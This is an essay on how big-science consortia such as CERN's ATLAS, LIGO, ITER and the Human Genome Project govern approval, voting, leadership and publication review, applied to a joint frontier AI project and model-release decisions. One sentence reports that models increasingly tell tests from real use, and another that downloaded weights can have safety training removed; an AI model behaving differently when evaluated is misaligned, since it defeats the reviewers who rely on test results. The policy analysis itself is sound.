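# Governance lessons from big-science consortia for collaborative frontier model development

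## What is a big-science consortium, and why compare it with an AI project?

Big science is research that depends on an instrument or a dataset too costly for one university, and often for one country. Scientists usually organise it through a consortium, a group of legally separate institutions that pool money, people or equipment for a single project. In *America and the International Future of Science*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences expects the next generation of telescopes, particle accelerators and deep-ocean facilities to cost more than any single country is likely to provide, unless the work is directly tied to that country's economic or security interests.

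In a consortium, unlike a company, several governments or agencies share the cost of one machine or one body of data, and most of the scientists who use it work for their own universities and laboratories. The project's leaders therefore cannot simply dismiss them. At ATLAS, one of the large experiments at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, representative groups approve almost every decision. The elected leader is called the Spokesperson, and the Nautilus article *Who Really Found the Higgs Boson* describes one holder of the post as speaking for the physicists but having no command over them.

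### Four consortia

Twelve states founded CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, in the 1950s, and 25 member states now run it. CERN is the host laboratory (the organisation that owns the site and the main machine) for the Large Hadron Collider, or LHC, a ring in which protons collide at very high energy. According to CERN's *Our Member States*, more than 600 institutes and universities use its facilities. CERN pays for machines such as the LHC but only part of the cost of the experiments, and funding agencies in the participating countries pay the rest. Each experiment has its own collaboration, the formal body of scientists and institutes that builds and runs it and publishes under one name. ATLAS, one of these collaborations, reports in *The Collaboration* that it has over 5,500 members and 3,000 scientific authors, from more than 170 institutions in 40 countries.

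The LIGO Scientific Collaboration searches for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from violent events such as black-hole mergers. According to its *Who We Are*, the collaboration was founded in 1997 and has more than 1,000 scientists from over 100 institutions in 18 countries, who work with two detectors in the United States and one in Germany. The LIGO Laboratory is a separate body and, according to its *Our Collaborations*, the collaboration's largest member.

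The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and produced the first sequence of human DNA, about 92% complete at the end. NHGRI, in *Human Genome Project*, lists 20 universities and research centres in six countries that did the sequencing, and puts the cost at roughly $3 billion. (NHGRI is the US National Human Genome Research Institute, one of the project's funders.)

ITER is a reactor under construction in southern France, meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the Sun, can supply energy on a large scale. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States. According to ITER's *In a Few Lines*, Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and each other member bears 9.1%, and research operation is expected to begin in 2034. Members make nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components and buildings instead of cash, and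 each member buys these through its own domestic agency, which has its own staff and budget.

Consortia differ a good deal in how much their central organization controls. CERN has its own budget and builds its own accelerators. The ITER Organization mostly assembles parts that seven other agencies ordered. The genome project's centres each ran their own equipment instead of sharing a machine, and pooled the sequence they produced.

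### Models, weights and forms of release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers build one by passing huge amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple connected units, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections to correct the network's mistakes. Those strengths, stored as numbers, are the model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training that occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without repeating that work, although the largest models still need substantial computing power and technical skill.

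A release decision determines whether a developer makes a model available, to whom and in what form. The developer can keep the model for internal use or limit access to a few partners, such as security researchers or government testers. It can offer hosted access, in which users send requests to the model while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats these options as points on a spectrum, with the release of weights, data and code together at the far end.

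These options differ most in what a developer can take back. A developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it, cut off an abusive customer, update the safeguards or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses them over any copy that someone downloads. Whoever holds that copy can remove the safety training and pass the altered version on without the developer knowing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open-weight release one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse that decision. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models itself, co-authored the framework, which gives the point some weight.

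A developer can immediately cut off a partner who only queries a hosted model, but if the partner receives the weights, the developer has to rely on a contract and the partner's computer security. Users of a hosted model also keep the answers they have collected. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, in which engineers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival can use this technique to copy part of a model's ability without obtaining its weights.

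Open release still has considerable benefits, which Tse and colleagues set out: outside researchers can check a developer's claims, hospitals or ministries can keep sensitive data on site, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model themselves when no company would do it for them. But a developer who publishes weights has to be right the first time, which calls for two precautions. The first is staged release, which widens access in steps with a review before each one. The second is a stricter risk threshold, meaning a level of measured danger, set in advance, at which a stated action must follow. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should set these thresholds lower for open-weight models, because no later safeguard will make up for an error. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a related case for tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

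### What makes a decision credible

Most people whom a model release could affect will never see the evidence behind it, because much of it is technical and some, such as detailed results from tests on biological weapons, would be dangerous to publish. A credible decision is one they still have reason to trust. It must pass four tests: the people who made it were competent, they had no stake in the outcome, the rules they followed were binding, and those rules were fixed in advance.

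- Competence: did the people who decided understand the evidence? This is harder for AI than it may sound. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a reviewer has to judge whether a reassuring test result means anything.
- Independence from the outcome: would the people who decided gain if the project went ahead? Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), staff may not take instructions from any government. That protects them from political pressure. It does nothing about the physicist who has spent ten years on a detector and wants to see it switched on.
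- Rules fixed beforehand: did the standard exist before anyone knew the result? A team that chooses its threshold after the test can always choose one that the model passes.
- Power to bind: can the decision stop those who want to go ahead? An expert panel that only gives advice fails here, however good the advice.

Experience in big science supports parts of this list. *Bold Ambition*, a report from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, recommends strong scientific leadership on oversight boards, regular independent reviews, and agreement beforehand on how partners will change a project's goals. It also describes how ITER suffered from a lack of power to bind its members. A 2013 audit showed that the central organisation could not manage the members' domestic agencies, on which it depended for most of the machine. But the Academy wrote its principles to help projects succeed, and a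 project can meet its own goals without giving outsiders any reason to trust its judgement of risk.

Reviewers who are both competent and independent are also hard to find, because the people who understand a new machine best are usually the people who built it. A large consortium can partly solve this problem by calling on members who know the field but did not produce the result under review, an option a small company lacks.

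### Why people propose pooling for AI

The first similarity between big physics projects and frontier AI is their cost. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected single training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions. He thought the largest might need a five-gigawatt data centre by 2030, drawing about as much power as a city of a million people. At that price, no university or start-up could take part, and few states could do so alone. His forecast assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models, and he accepts that the case for joint projects would be much weaker otherwise.

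This is why some people have proposed a "CERN for AI". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that people use the phrase for quite different things, from a shared supply of computing power for researchers to a centre that works only on AI safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlines a safety project of the latter kind, modelled on CERN and ITER, which would get access to leading models through agreements with their developers. One argument against pooling work in a single large project is that several separate projects may try more approaches to safety and learn faster.

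Cost is a weaker reason to pool resources in AI than in physics. No company wants to buy a particle collider, so physicists must pool public money or go without. AI has the direct economic and security ties that the American Academy names as the exception, and companies and governments with such interests may well pay alone. Belfield counts five to ten very large companies that matter at the frontier. Cost is therefore a reason to pool mainly for those who cannot keep up, such as universities and middle-sized states. The leaders need a different reason, and Belfield suggests that a joint project could be more legitimate than a corporate or national one, and less prone to misuse. Whether that holds depends on how the project makes its decisions.

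### What earlier research claims to have learned

*Big Science Collaborations* (Robinson, 2021) examines how rival states manage to build large machines together. Robinson draws on field work at CERN, ITER and the International Space Station to identify two central conditions: a shift in the core interests of the major powers, and many different organisations coming together around a common goal. Innovative leadership and funding then help to complete the project. He suggests that diplomats could use the same means in other areas where negotiations have stalled.

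All three of his projects survived, so we can't tell from them whether failed projects had the same advantages. His article also appeared a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The CERN Council responded by suspending Russia's observer status, according to an essay from Chatham House, the London policy institute, but Russia remains a full member of ITER. If cooperation depends on the interests of major powers, it can break down when those interests change again.

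Other scholars doubt that CERN's lessons apply even to the rest of science. Chompalov, Genuth and Shrum (2002), in *The organization of scientific collaborations*, compared 53 multi-institution projects in physics and allied fields and sorted them into four types, from bureaucratic to participatory. The particle physics projects were overwhelmingly participatory. They traced the usual picture of collaborative science as informal and collective to a narrow focus on particle physics, and concluded that extending it to collaborations in general was unjustified. An AI project modelled only on ATLAS would therefore follow an unusual case. The study also found that collaborations whose teams depend more on each other to gather and analyse data tend to have less centralised leadership and less formal rules, a pattern that may also hold for AI projects.

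The same three researchers later wrote a book, *Structures of Scientific Collaboration*. According to a 2008 review in American Scientist, they found that bureaucracy usually helped keep a group on task, that trust between members did not seem generally important, and that conflict did little apparent harm. The American Academy, by contrast, places trust among the foundations of a successful partnership. The book has more systematic evidence, from interviews across dozens of projects, though at least some of its findings about success reflect participants' own opinions of how things went. In both accounts, early arrangements matter a great deal.

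ITER's record since its reform shows that good governance can't solve every problem. The Academy credits a new director-general, nominated in late 2014, with restoring confidence in the project. Yet *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*, in Physics World, reports that the 2016 plan scheduled first plasma for 2025, and that the 2024 plan moved the start of operation to 2034.

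### Publishing knowledge and releasing a tool

Article II of CERN's Convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. The publication requirement poses little safety risk to the member states, because an ATLAS paper can teach readers about the Higgs boson without giving them access to a collider. If the paper is wrong, other physicists can correct it, and the correction replaces the error.

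If a consortium trained a frontier model and applied CERN's publication rule to the weights, it would give every reader the model itself. Chatham House observes that CERN does mainly pure science, whereas some risks of AI appear only once people use a particular application. By then a correction may come too late, since those who hold the old weights can ignore it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* identifies the same difficulty for a joint frontier project, which would have to build technology powerful enough to matter while keeping dangerous systems from spreading.

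## Who decides what in a large physics collaboration?

Several bodies share power over an experiment at CERN, and none of them could carry it out alone. Governments control the laboratory's budget, the laboratory controls the collider, and the scientists who build a detector decide how to run it and what to publish. ATLAS went through all of these bodies as it developed from an idea into a working detector.

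### How CERN approves an experiment

Nordberg (2022), in *How do Large Collaborations Work?*, dates the first plans for ATLAS to the mid-1980s, when interested physicists began to meet in informal groups that nobody had appointed. Wells (2024), in *Governance of CERN and the Large Experiments*, calls such a group a "proto-Collaboration", which proposes a detector and a set of measurements to make with CERN's equipment.

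The proposal goes to the LHC Experiments Committee, a panel of independent experts from many countries convened by CERN's director for research. The physicists submit it in stages, first as an expression of interest, then a letter of intent, and finally detailed technical design reports. The committee received four proposals for the LHC's general-purpose detectors. Two of the teams merged in 1992 to become ATLAS, a third became CMS, its main rival, and the fourth did not get the detector it had proposed.

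The committee only makes recommendations, and the Research Board decides whether to approve or refuse an experiment. The Director-General chairs the board, which also includes the other directors, the heads of CERN's departments and the chairs of the scientific committees. The board considers the committee's scientific advice, the experiment's finances, and how much work the experiment would create for CERN's own engineers and technicians.

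Formally, the CERN Council has the final say. Each member state's government appoints two delegates to it, regardless of the country's size. The Council decides through the Medium Term Plan, a five-year programme and budget for the whole laboratory, so a government that disliked one detector would have to object to it as part of a much larger package. In practice, this probably leaves most scientific decisions to the committee and the Research Board.

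The procedure provides competent review, because specialists examine the proposal before any official does. The review is less independent. According to Wells, the Director-General and the director for research are automatically members of the experiments committee, so the laboratory's leaders can be in the room while outside experts discuss a proposal. This matters little when CERN is choosing between two teams of physicists, since it has no obvious reason to favour either, but it would matter more if the question were whether CERN should run its own machine.

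The committee also continues its review after CERN approves an experiment. It compares the experiment's progress with milestones that CERN set at approval, and it reports problems to the experiment, CERN's management and the funding agencies.

### The laboratory and the experiment

After approval, the physicists form an official collaboration that remains separate from CERN. CERN pays for the accelerators, while the collaboration's institutes build the detector, mostly by supplying parts, and share its operating costs. CERN usually takes part as one of these institutes.

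CERN and the ATLAS collaboration each have powers that the other lacks. CERN can refuse to approve an experiment, and it operates the collider that the ATLAS detector depends on for data. But CERN's Director-General doesn't choose the leader of ATLAS, and the collaboration publishes results under its own name. Two documents connect CERN and the collaboration. CERN's General Conditions are legally binding and set rules for everyone who works on an experiment there. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) records what each institute will contribute. Nordberg describes the ATLAS memorandum as a non-binding agreement based on best effort.

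An AI project could copy this arrangement, with one organisation running the data centre and another training and studying the model, but the host would be in a weaker position than CERN. Physicists need the collider for as long as they want new data, so CERN keeps its influence for decades. Once a team had trained a model and held a copy of the weights, it would need far less from its host because it could run the model elsewhere. The host would therefore have to secure its powers over the model's release before training ended.

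### Why the managers of ATLAS cannot give orders

The Collaboration Board is the highest authority within ATLAS, and each institute has one vote on it. The host laboratory gets no extra votes. The board approves the collaboration's major actions and, according to ATLAS, elects the Spokesperson for a two-year term, renewable once. One or two deputies assist the Spokesperson, along with coordinators for technical matters, for money and staff, and for upgrades.

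An Executive Board connects these managers to the people who do the work. In the 2024 organisation chart that Wells reproduces, the board includes the leaders of the main parts of the detector, the coordinators for data-taking, computing and physics analysis, and the chair of the publications committee. Financial questions go to a separate Resources Review Board, where the funding agencies sit.

Nordberg, who works on resources at CERN, describes how ATLAS handles hard choices. Managers try to break a problem into smaller ones. Working groups then develop alternative solutions and propose the one they think best, and the Collaboration Board approves it. Managers steer this process but can't dictate its result. They also put off difficult decisions for as long as the schedule allows. This is often sensible for a technical choice, because engineers can learn more about rival designs in the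 meantime. The delay also gives the losing side time to accept the outcome.

The main reason for this style is that the Spokesperson controls very little of what the project needs. Nordberg compares the construction of ATLAS to a potluck party, where each guest brings a dish. Institutes pledged particular pieces of the detector, and a common fund, to which they all paid a sort of tax, covered the rest. The construction budget was 475 million Swiss francs in 1995 prices, excluding staff, and it held no central reserve. If an institute insisted on its own design for a component, the Spokesperson had no salaries to withhold and little money to offer, and so had to rely on persuasion.

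A dispute at another experiment supports this explanation. Virgo is a gravitational-wave detector near Pisa, and its host, the European Gravitational Observatory (EGO), planned a new body called VirgoLab to operate it. The plan relied on matrix management, in which staff answer to a project leader as well as to their home department. In *Initial Comments on VirgoLab organization proposal*, Losurdo objected that project leaders can manage staff this way only if their organisation pays people's salaries or influences their careers. VirgoLab could do neither without far more staff and money. EGO went on to set up VirgoLab as a "distributed laboratory" that depends on contributions from many European institutes, so Losurdo's objection still largely applies.

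Nordberg writes as an insider and lists the principles of ATLAS without recording the times they failed. His explanation based on money and staffing is still convincing, because it doesn't depend on physicists being unusually agreeable. By the same reasoning, the director of an AI consortium would probably have to negotiate, as the ATLAS Spokesperson does, if member companies and universities kept their engineers on their own payrolls. A project that hired its own staff and owned its own chips could be run much more like a company.

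### One vote each, or votes by work?

The bylaws of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2024) give larger groups more votes and measure size in hours of work. A member's contribution is the number of hours a week they spend on LIGO research, divided by 35, which the bylaws treat as a full week. A researcher who spends all 35 hours on LIGO counts as 1. A professor who has 20 hours a week for research and spends half of them on LIGO counts as 10 ÷ 35, or about 0.29.

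Adding up the members gives the group's contribution. The group's seats on the collaboration's council equal that figure divided by five, rounded up. Suppose that a collaboration consists of three groups, which contribute 4, 5 and 12:

| Group's contribution | Share of all work | Seats under LIGO's rule | Share of seats | Share of votes under ATLAS's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 1 | 20% | 33% |
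| 5 | 24% | 1 | 20% | 33% |
| 12 | 57% | 3 | 60% | 33% |

The largest group can win any simple-majority vote by itself under LIGO's rule, but under the ATLAS rule the two smaller groups can outvote it, even though they do less than half of the work.

One vote per institute favours small institutes and countries whose scientists are spread over many universities. Ten small university teams have ten votes, while a national laboratory with as many physicists as all ten combined has one. LIGO's formula favours big groups, but rounding up reduces their advantage. A group that contributes 1 gets a full seat, the same as a group that contributes 5. This could tempt a large group to split into small ones, but the bylaws make that difficult because a new group needs two-thirds of the council's votes, not counting abstentions.

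Neither rule is obviously the natural one for science, and the people planning a successor to LIGO's council have proposed dropping the formula. The successor, the International Gravitational-Wave Observatory Network (IGWN), would unite LIGO with its partners in Italy and Japan. The draft bylaws of IGWN (2024) would give one representative to each group above a minimum level of effort, although the draft left the minimum blank and allowed for additions. This is close to the ATLAS rule, except that the minimum would exclude very small groups.

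An AI consortium might be tempted to allocate council seats by computing power or money instead of hours of work. If one company supplied 80% of the computing power and eight universities supplied 2.5% each, LIGO's formula would give the company 16 seats and the universities 8 between them. With two-thirds of the council, the company could choose or remove the leader, and the universities would be little more than advisers. But few companies would join if each institute had one vote, because the universities could then outvote the company eight to one and publish a model trained mostly on its machines.

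Allocating seats by computing power would also be worse than allocating them by work. LIGO caps the contribution of each person, so a rich university that wants more seats has to find more people who do research for LIGO. A company can buy or rent chips much faster, and could gain control of a council shortly before an important vote. Seats based on money would have the same weakness, and would give the most power to the members with the largest investment to recover, who have the strongest reason to want a release.

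### Electing leaders and removing them

LIGO's council elects the Spokesperson to a two-year term by secret ballot and, unlike the ATLAS board, can keep re-electing the same person. The Spokesperson proposes many of the other leaders, including a deputy, the chairs of the five divisions and the members of the committee that drafts the scientific programme. The council must ratify these choices. It also approves the programme and any change to the bylaws. Most decisions need only a simple majority of the votes cast.

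When members cannot agree, LIGO's bylaws empower the Spokesperson to resolve "differences and deadlocks in any issues arising", so the collaboration can prefer agreement without giving every objector a veto. This is a broad power for someone who supposedly only coordinates, and it includes a duty to see that the approval process for a publication concludes, within the council's policies.

The council's main protection against misuse is its power to dismiss a Spokesperson, which takes two-thirds of the votes cast. Abstentions do not count, so in a council of 90 where 30 members abstain, 40 votes are enough. The Spokesperson may remove the elected leader of a working group in exceptional cases if the Management Team consents. However, the Spokesperson chairs that team and appoints the holders of eight of its seats, so its consent may be easier to get than it sounds. Other seats belong to the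 LIGO Laboratory, elected heads of working groups and two members elected by the council.

LIGO separates laboratory and collaboration less sharply than CERN does. The collaboration reports to a directorate of four people: the laboratory's director and deputy director, and the collaboration's Spokesperson and deputy. The laboratory's two leaders also sit on the collaboration's Management Team. This must make coordination easier, but it gives the laboratory a role in the collaboration's internal decisions that CERN's management does not have at ATLAS.

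The rules change fairly often. In August 2025 the LIGO Scientific Collaboration made early-career members of its academic advisory committee automatic members of the council, and it has since updated the rule on expelling members. Election procedures are in a separate handbook, Freise, Tanner and colleagues (2026), *Policies and Procedures of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration*, last updated on 4 September 2026. Under the 2024 bylaws, committees may change their own working procedures, but policy changes need the council's approval. This keeps leaders from quietly rewriting the rules that bind everyone else. But a majority of the council could still change a policy during a dispute, so the policies are less firmly fixed in advance than a sceptical outsider might want.

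### How long does agreement take?

The attempt to create IGWN is a good test of decision by consensus, because three collaborations had to agree on how to share power. LIGO, Virgo and Japan's KAGRA already analysed their data and published together. According to EGO's *Essence of IGWN* (2024), their separate management structures caused inefficiency and a feeling that some groups contributed less than their share. A LIGO Laboratory plan aimed, among other things, to end the duplication caused by making decisions in several places.

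A joint committee began drafting a charter and bylaws in early 2024. In April, Gemme (2024), in *IGWN*, told EGO's governing council that there was consensus on the idea of a single organisation but notable concern about how it would work, especially among partners outside the United States. They were concerned because the four detectors, on three continents, had different funders, and because part of the design seemed to suit the LIGO Laboratory better than Virgo. Many also thought the timetable was too aggressive. LIGO's council had extended the existing three-way agreement only until 31 May 2026, and had resolved that any later cooperation would need a substantially different structure.

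The timetable then slipped. The LIGO Laboratory had planned to have draft rules by June 2025, but IGWN, whose first board took office in January 2025, later expected to release its initial charter, bylaws and programme in October 2025. It expected to invite existing groups in early 2026 and to be fully operational in early 2027. LIGO's *Beginning of IGWN Organization*, a project tracker entry, listed 5 January 2026 as the date for the first members.

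In March 2026 the Spokesperson and deputy wrote in the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *LIGO Magazine* (2026) that the details of the move to the new body "continue to be hammered out", and acknowledged that the change was causing uncertainty and even anxiety. Polgraw's *News from LVK meeting in Pisa, 9-13 March 2026* (2026) still called the transition "planned". EGO's *Marie Anne Bizouard elected as spokesperson of Virgo* (2026) reports that Virgo's groups chose their own spokesperson that month, for a term that began in May. Rieger's abstract for a June conference, *15 years of the LIGO Magazine* (2026), described the community as moving rapidly towards the new body. LIGO issued a new edition of its own handbook in September, which suggests that the collaborations had not yet given up their separate rules. LIGO's leaders planned to use an observing run in the autumn of 2026 to test working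 in a more unified way.

If IGWN meets its current date, the change will have taken about three years from the first drafts. Seeking consensus explains only part of that time, because a vote in LIGO's council could not have compelled Italian or Japanese funding agencies to accept a new structure, and a majority that tried to force the change might have lost its partners. The draft charter of IGWN (2024) would require two-thirds of the votes cast for any later change, so its drafters evidently did not consider unanimity practical.

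The three collaborations kept publishing during the long negotiation, releasing 22 papers in the second half of 2025. For one of them, on the clearest black-hole merger yet recorded, LIGO appointed a team of six writers in June, and the paper appeared in September after several rounds of internal review. A small team with a clear task and a fixed deadline can evidently work fast inside such a collaboration, though decisions about who will hold power take much longer.

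An AI consortium would have to consider carefully what happens by default while its members disagree. If a model is withheld until every member consents, slow agreement delays its benefits, but no dangerous model is released in the meantime. If the model is already available and withdrawing it requires consensus, one reluctant member can keep a harmful system running. Giving someone the LIGO Spokesperson's power to break deadlocks would help in the second case, provided that person was willing to use it.

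### Who goes unheard

Consensus can look more inclusive than it is. At ATLAS, institutes hold the votes, so the collaboration's 1,200 doctoral students can affect a vote only through their university's representative, who may also be their thesis supervisor. LIGO's council did not give early-career researchers their own places until 2025, about 28 years after the collaboration began. IGWN's draft would go further by letting researchers without permanent posts elect representatives from among themselves to reserved seats.

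The same draft would let the council settle ordinary matters by consensus, but any voter could demand a secret ballot if a vote was needed. The secret ballot would help protect people who hesitate to contradict a senior colleague in a meeting, although a council that believes it has reached consensus may never hold a vote. In the proposed executive committee, all ballots would be open and the Spokesperson would have the final say.

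Nationality may matter too. Stephen Fairhurst of Cardiff University is the first LIGO Spokesperson from an institution outside the United States, according to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *LSC Welcomes New Spokesperson*. LIGO's two detectors and its largest member are American, so this does not prove that anyone was shut out. Partners outside the United States were also able to influence the talks over IGWN with their objections, because their governments paid for detectors that the network needed.

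Students had no such leverage. Consensus seems to protect members who could damage the project by leaving much more than it protects people with nothing to withdraw. In an AI consortium, the members with leverage would include whoever supplied the chips, data or money. The people without it would include junior safety researchers, who might be the first to notice a problem with a model, and nearly everyone outside the project whom the model's release could harm.

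## How does a collaboration decide that a result is ready to publish?

A large collaboration publishes under the names of hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom took no part in the analysis they are signing. LIGO and ATLAS therefore use internal review, in which members who did not produce a result examine it before the collaboration releases it. Journal referees usually can't inspect the detector or rerun the analysis, so many kinds of mistake will get through unless the internal reviewers catch them.

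### How LIGO reviews a paper

Any paper that reports LIGO's observations on behalf of the whole collaboration goes through review. Under the publication policy of the LIGO Scientific Collaboration (2018), the leader of each member group first judged whether a paper by a few members needed review. The leader had to submit the paper if it used data from one of the collaboration's instruments or grew largely out of work with other members. A paper could also need review if it used the collaboration's software or equipment for its scientific work, or if it made any statement that might reflect on the collaboration.

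The 2018 policy gave all members two weeks to comment on a full-collaboration paper. An earlier memo, the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *LSC Review Procedures* (2015), shows how those two weeks fitted into the whole timetable. By August 2023 the handbook by Freise and colleagues had replaced them with several shorter periods:

| Stage | 2015 memo | August 2023 handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on an early draft | None required | At least one week |
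| Comments on complete results | Two weeks, after a presentation to members | At least one week, with a presentation to members |
| Approval | Executive Committee, at its monthly meeting | Management Team, which should respond within a week |
| Final comments, on serious errors only | One week | One week |
| Comments from outside scientists | Two weeks before submission to a journal | No separate period before submission |

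Members still get at least three weeks in total, but they now see a draft before its scope is fixed. The 2015 steps added up to about eight weeks, including time for revisions, plus any wait for the committee's next meeting.

Two sets of reviewers examine the paper under the 2023 rules. One set checks the results. Following procedures that the handbook still marked as a draft, they trace every number and plot to its source, rerun the code to check that it reproduces the figures, and sign off individually. The other set, members of an Editorial Board, checks whether the paper presents its results fairly, for example whether the abstract claims too much or the text ignores work by outsiders. Board members grade their comments from "we suggest" to "we insist", and must consult each other before using the stronger grades.

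The Management Team can approve a paper only after both sets of reviewers confirm they are satisfied, and it may demand further changes. Virgo and KAGRA must also approve joint papers. The draft procedures tell members to request any significant change where colleagues can see it, so that a senior scientist can't have the wording altered in private.

The LIGO Scientific Collaboration added a third co-chair and two more regular members to the Editorial Board in August 2025, according to the change notes to the collaboration's bylaws. It has also revised the handbook several times since 2023.

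Under the 2018 policy, the Spokesperson handled disputes among reviewers or between reviewers and authors, and could ask the council to vote or let the Executive Committee vote on its behalf. The 2023 handbook keeps this procedure for papers by small groups. For other disputes, the working group's chairs first ask their division head for help. If that fails, the Spokesperson discusses the matter with the Management Team and decides. The council considers it only if the collaboration would have to change its policy.

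A member who thinks a paper is wrong therefore has no right to a council vote. The Spokesperson also appoints the Editorial Board, so one elected person has considerable influence over both the review and any appeal. The council can dismiss a Spokesperson who abuses this position, but that is a slow remedy for a dispute over one paper.

LIGO's reviewers are competent and did not do the work they review, but they are less independent of its outcome. Most of them will be listed as authors on the paper and will share the credit for any discovery, which gives them a reason to want an exciting result to be true. They would also share the embarrassment if it turned out to be false, so they have an incentive to be skeptical too.

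### How ATLAS compares

ATLAS follows a similar procedure. An editorial board from outside the analysis team examines each paper, and the draft goes to the whole collaboration before its managers approve it. *Some feedback from ATLAS* (De Almeida Dias and Vincter, 2020) acknowledged that the procedure could be "a long and sometimes painful process", which might continue after a student or junior researcher had left the experiment. ATLAS was then looking for steps that brought little benefit and could be dropped.

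ATLAS also opposed publishing the internal notes in which physicists document their analyses. It was mainly concerned that if outsiders counted these notes when giving credit, they would reward people who analyse data over people who build hardware or write software, and the experiment might lose its hardware and software builders. The concern is reasonable, but the policy means that outsiders can read the finished paper without seeing much of the evidence that persuaded the reviewers. A separate policy lets outside physicists, such as theorists, work with ATLAS members on results that ATLAS has not yet approved.

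### The fake signal of September 2010

Written rules can't show whether reviewers would recognise a real discovery. In 2010 nobody had yet detected a gravitational wave directly, and the field had an awkward history. Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, counts about half a dozen claims that all led to fierce arguments before scientists rejected them. (Collins is a sociologist who has followed the field for decades.)

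LIGO and Virgo prepared for a discovery with blind injections, fake signals that a few people secretly add to the data. They first tried this during an observing run that ended in 2007. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run*, a 2010 paper on that run, describes the purpose as testing the collaborations' "decision processes" as well as their analysis.

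One of these early tests partly failed. The fake signal arrived while the ground was shaking near LIGO's Louisiana detector, and a filter for poor-quality data removed that period from the search. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010), the analysts learned about the fake signal before they had checked the removed data for strong candidates, so they could practise their follow-up only on a signal they already knew was fake.

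The collaborations agreed in the autumn of 2009 to try again. Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, two LIGO scientists who took part, tell the story in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*. Only about five people, those with the technical skill to plant a signal, would know if and when it happened. Even many top managers would not know. The team could imitate a passing wave by using a magnetic field to nudge one of a detector's suspended mirrors by a tiny fraction of a proton's width. This would leave traces in certain data channels, which everyone else promised not to look at. The team might also plant nothing, so nobody could safely dismiss a strong signal as a fake.

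On 16 September 2010 an automatic alert woke Kanner, then a graduate student, at 2:40 in the morning. The data showed a "chirp", the rising tone that physicists expected from two black holes or neutron stars spiralling into each other. Nine people in the United States and Italy discussed it by phone for about half an hour, then had robotic telescopes look for a flash of light. The signal seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major, so members called it the Big Dog.

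They spent the next six months treating the signal as real. An early question was how often noise alone could produce one like it. A real wave should reach LIGO's two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, almost simultaneously, so the analysts shifted one detector's recording in time relative to the other's, which meant any match had to be a coincidence, and counted the matches. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves*, they concluded that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years.

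That figure could not rule out an unknown fault in the equipment, so other teams searched for one and found no plausible candidate. Others checked the telescope images for an afterglow and found none. *Big Dig*, an account by a co-chair of one of the reviews, calls this the first realistic test of the software that estimates the properties of a source, such as the masses of the two objects.

Members also had to agree on what to claim. Some wanted to announce a detection, others only "evidence", and some wanted to wait for a second signal. Kanner and Weinstein recall that hundreds of colleagues argued over every word of the paper. Members finally agreed on a title that claimed "evidence" for a direct detection, and Kanner and Weinstein say one can almost hear the compromise in it. A separate detection committee then checked the work. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, mentions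 a few remaining small inconsistencies and "mildly nagging worries".

On 14 March 2011, about 300 collaboration members met in Arcadia, California, and another 100 joined by video. They voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce a discovery, not knowing that the signal was fake. Jay Marx, director of the LIGO Laboratory, told them after the vote, when he opened an envelope he had been carrying for more than six months.

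The search had found the planted signal and estimated its form closely. But the analysts had concluded that the source was two black holes near Canis Major, while the injection team had meant to imitate a neutron star and a black hole in another part of the sky. Within hours the scientists traced the discrepancy to the injection software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error at one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these mistakes, they recovered the right answer. The injection team had therefore made the clearest errors, and the collaborations began to write procedures to prevent a repeat.

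Because the planted signal imitated a real wave, the test showed that the collaborations could recognise a real wave and agree to publish it, but not that they would reject an equipment fault that looked like one. Some members may also have found it easier to vote yes because they suspected that the signal was planted, and a planted signal would not have led to a false public claim.

### Why a possible fake changes behaviour

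Kanner and Weinstein argue that the possibility of a fake signal reduced bias in both directions. Some scientists doubted that the detectors of 2010 were sensitive enough to find anything, and might have kept looking for flaws until they found an excuse to dismiss the signal. Because fakes were possible, they had to accept that a clear signal could appear in the data. Others badly wanted a discovery and might have noticed only the evidence in its favour. They had to consider that a colleague might have planted the signal.

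This is the view of two insiders, who admit that the uncertainty was exhausting. The exercise had a second advantage that is easier to verify. It forced the collaborations to decide what evidence they would accept before a real discovery put careers and reputations at stake, and they used the results five years later.

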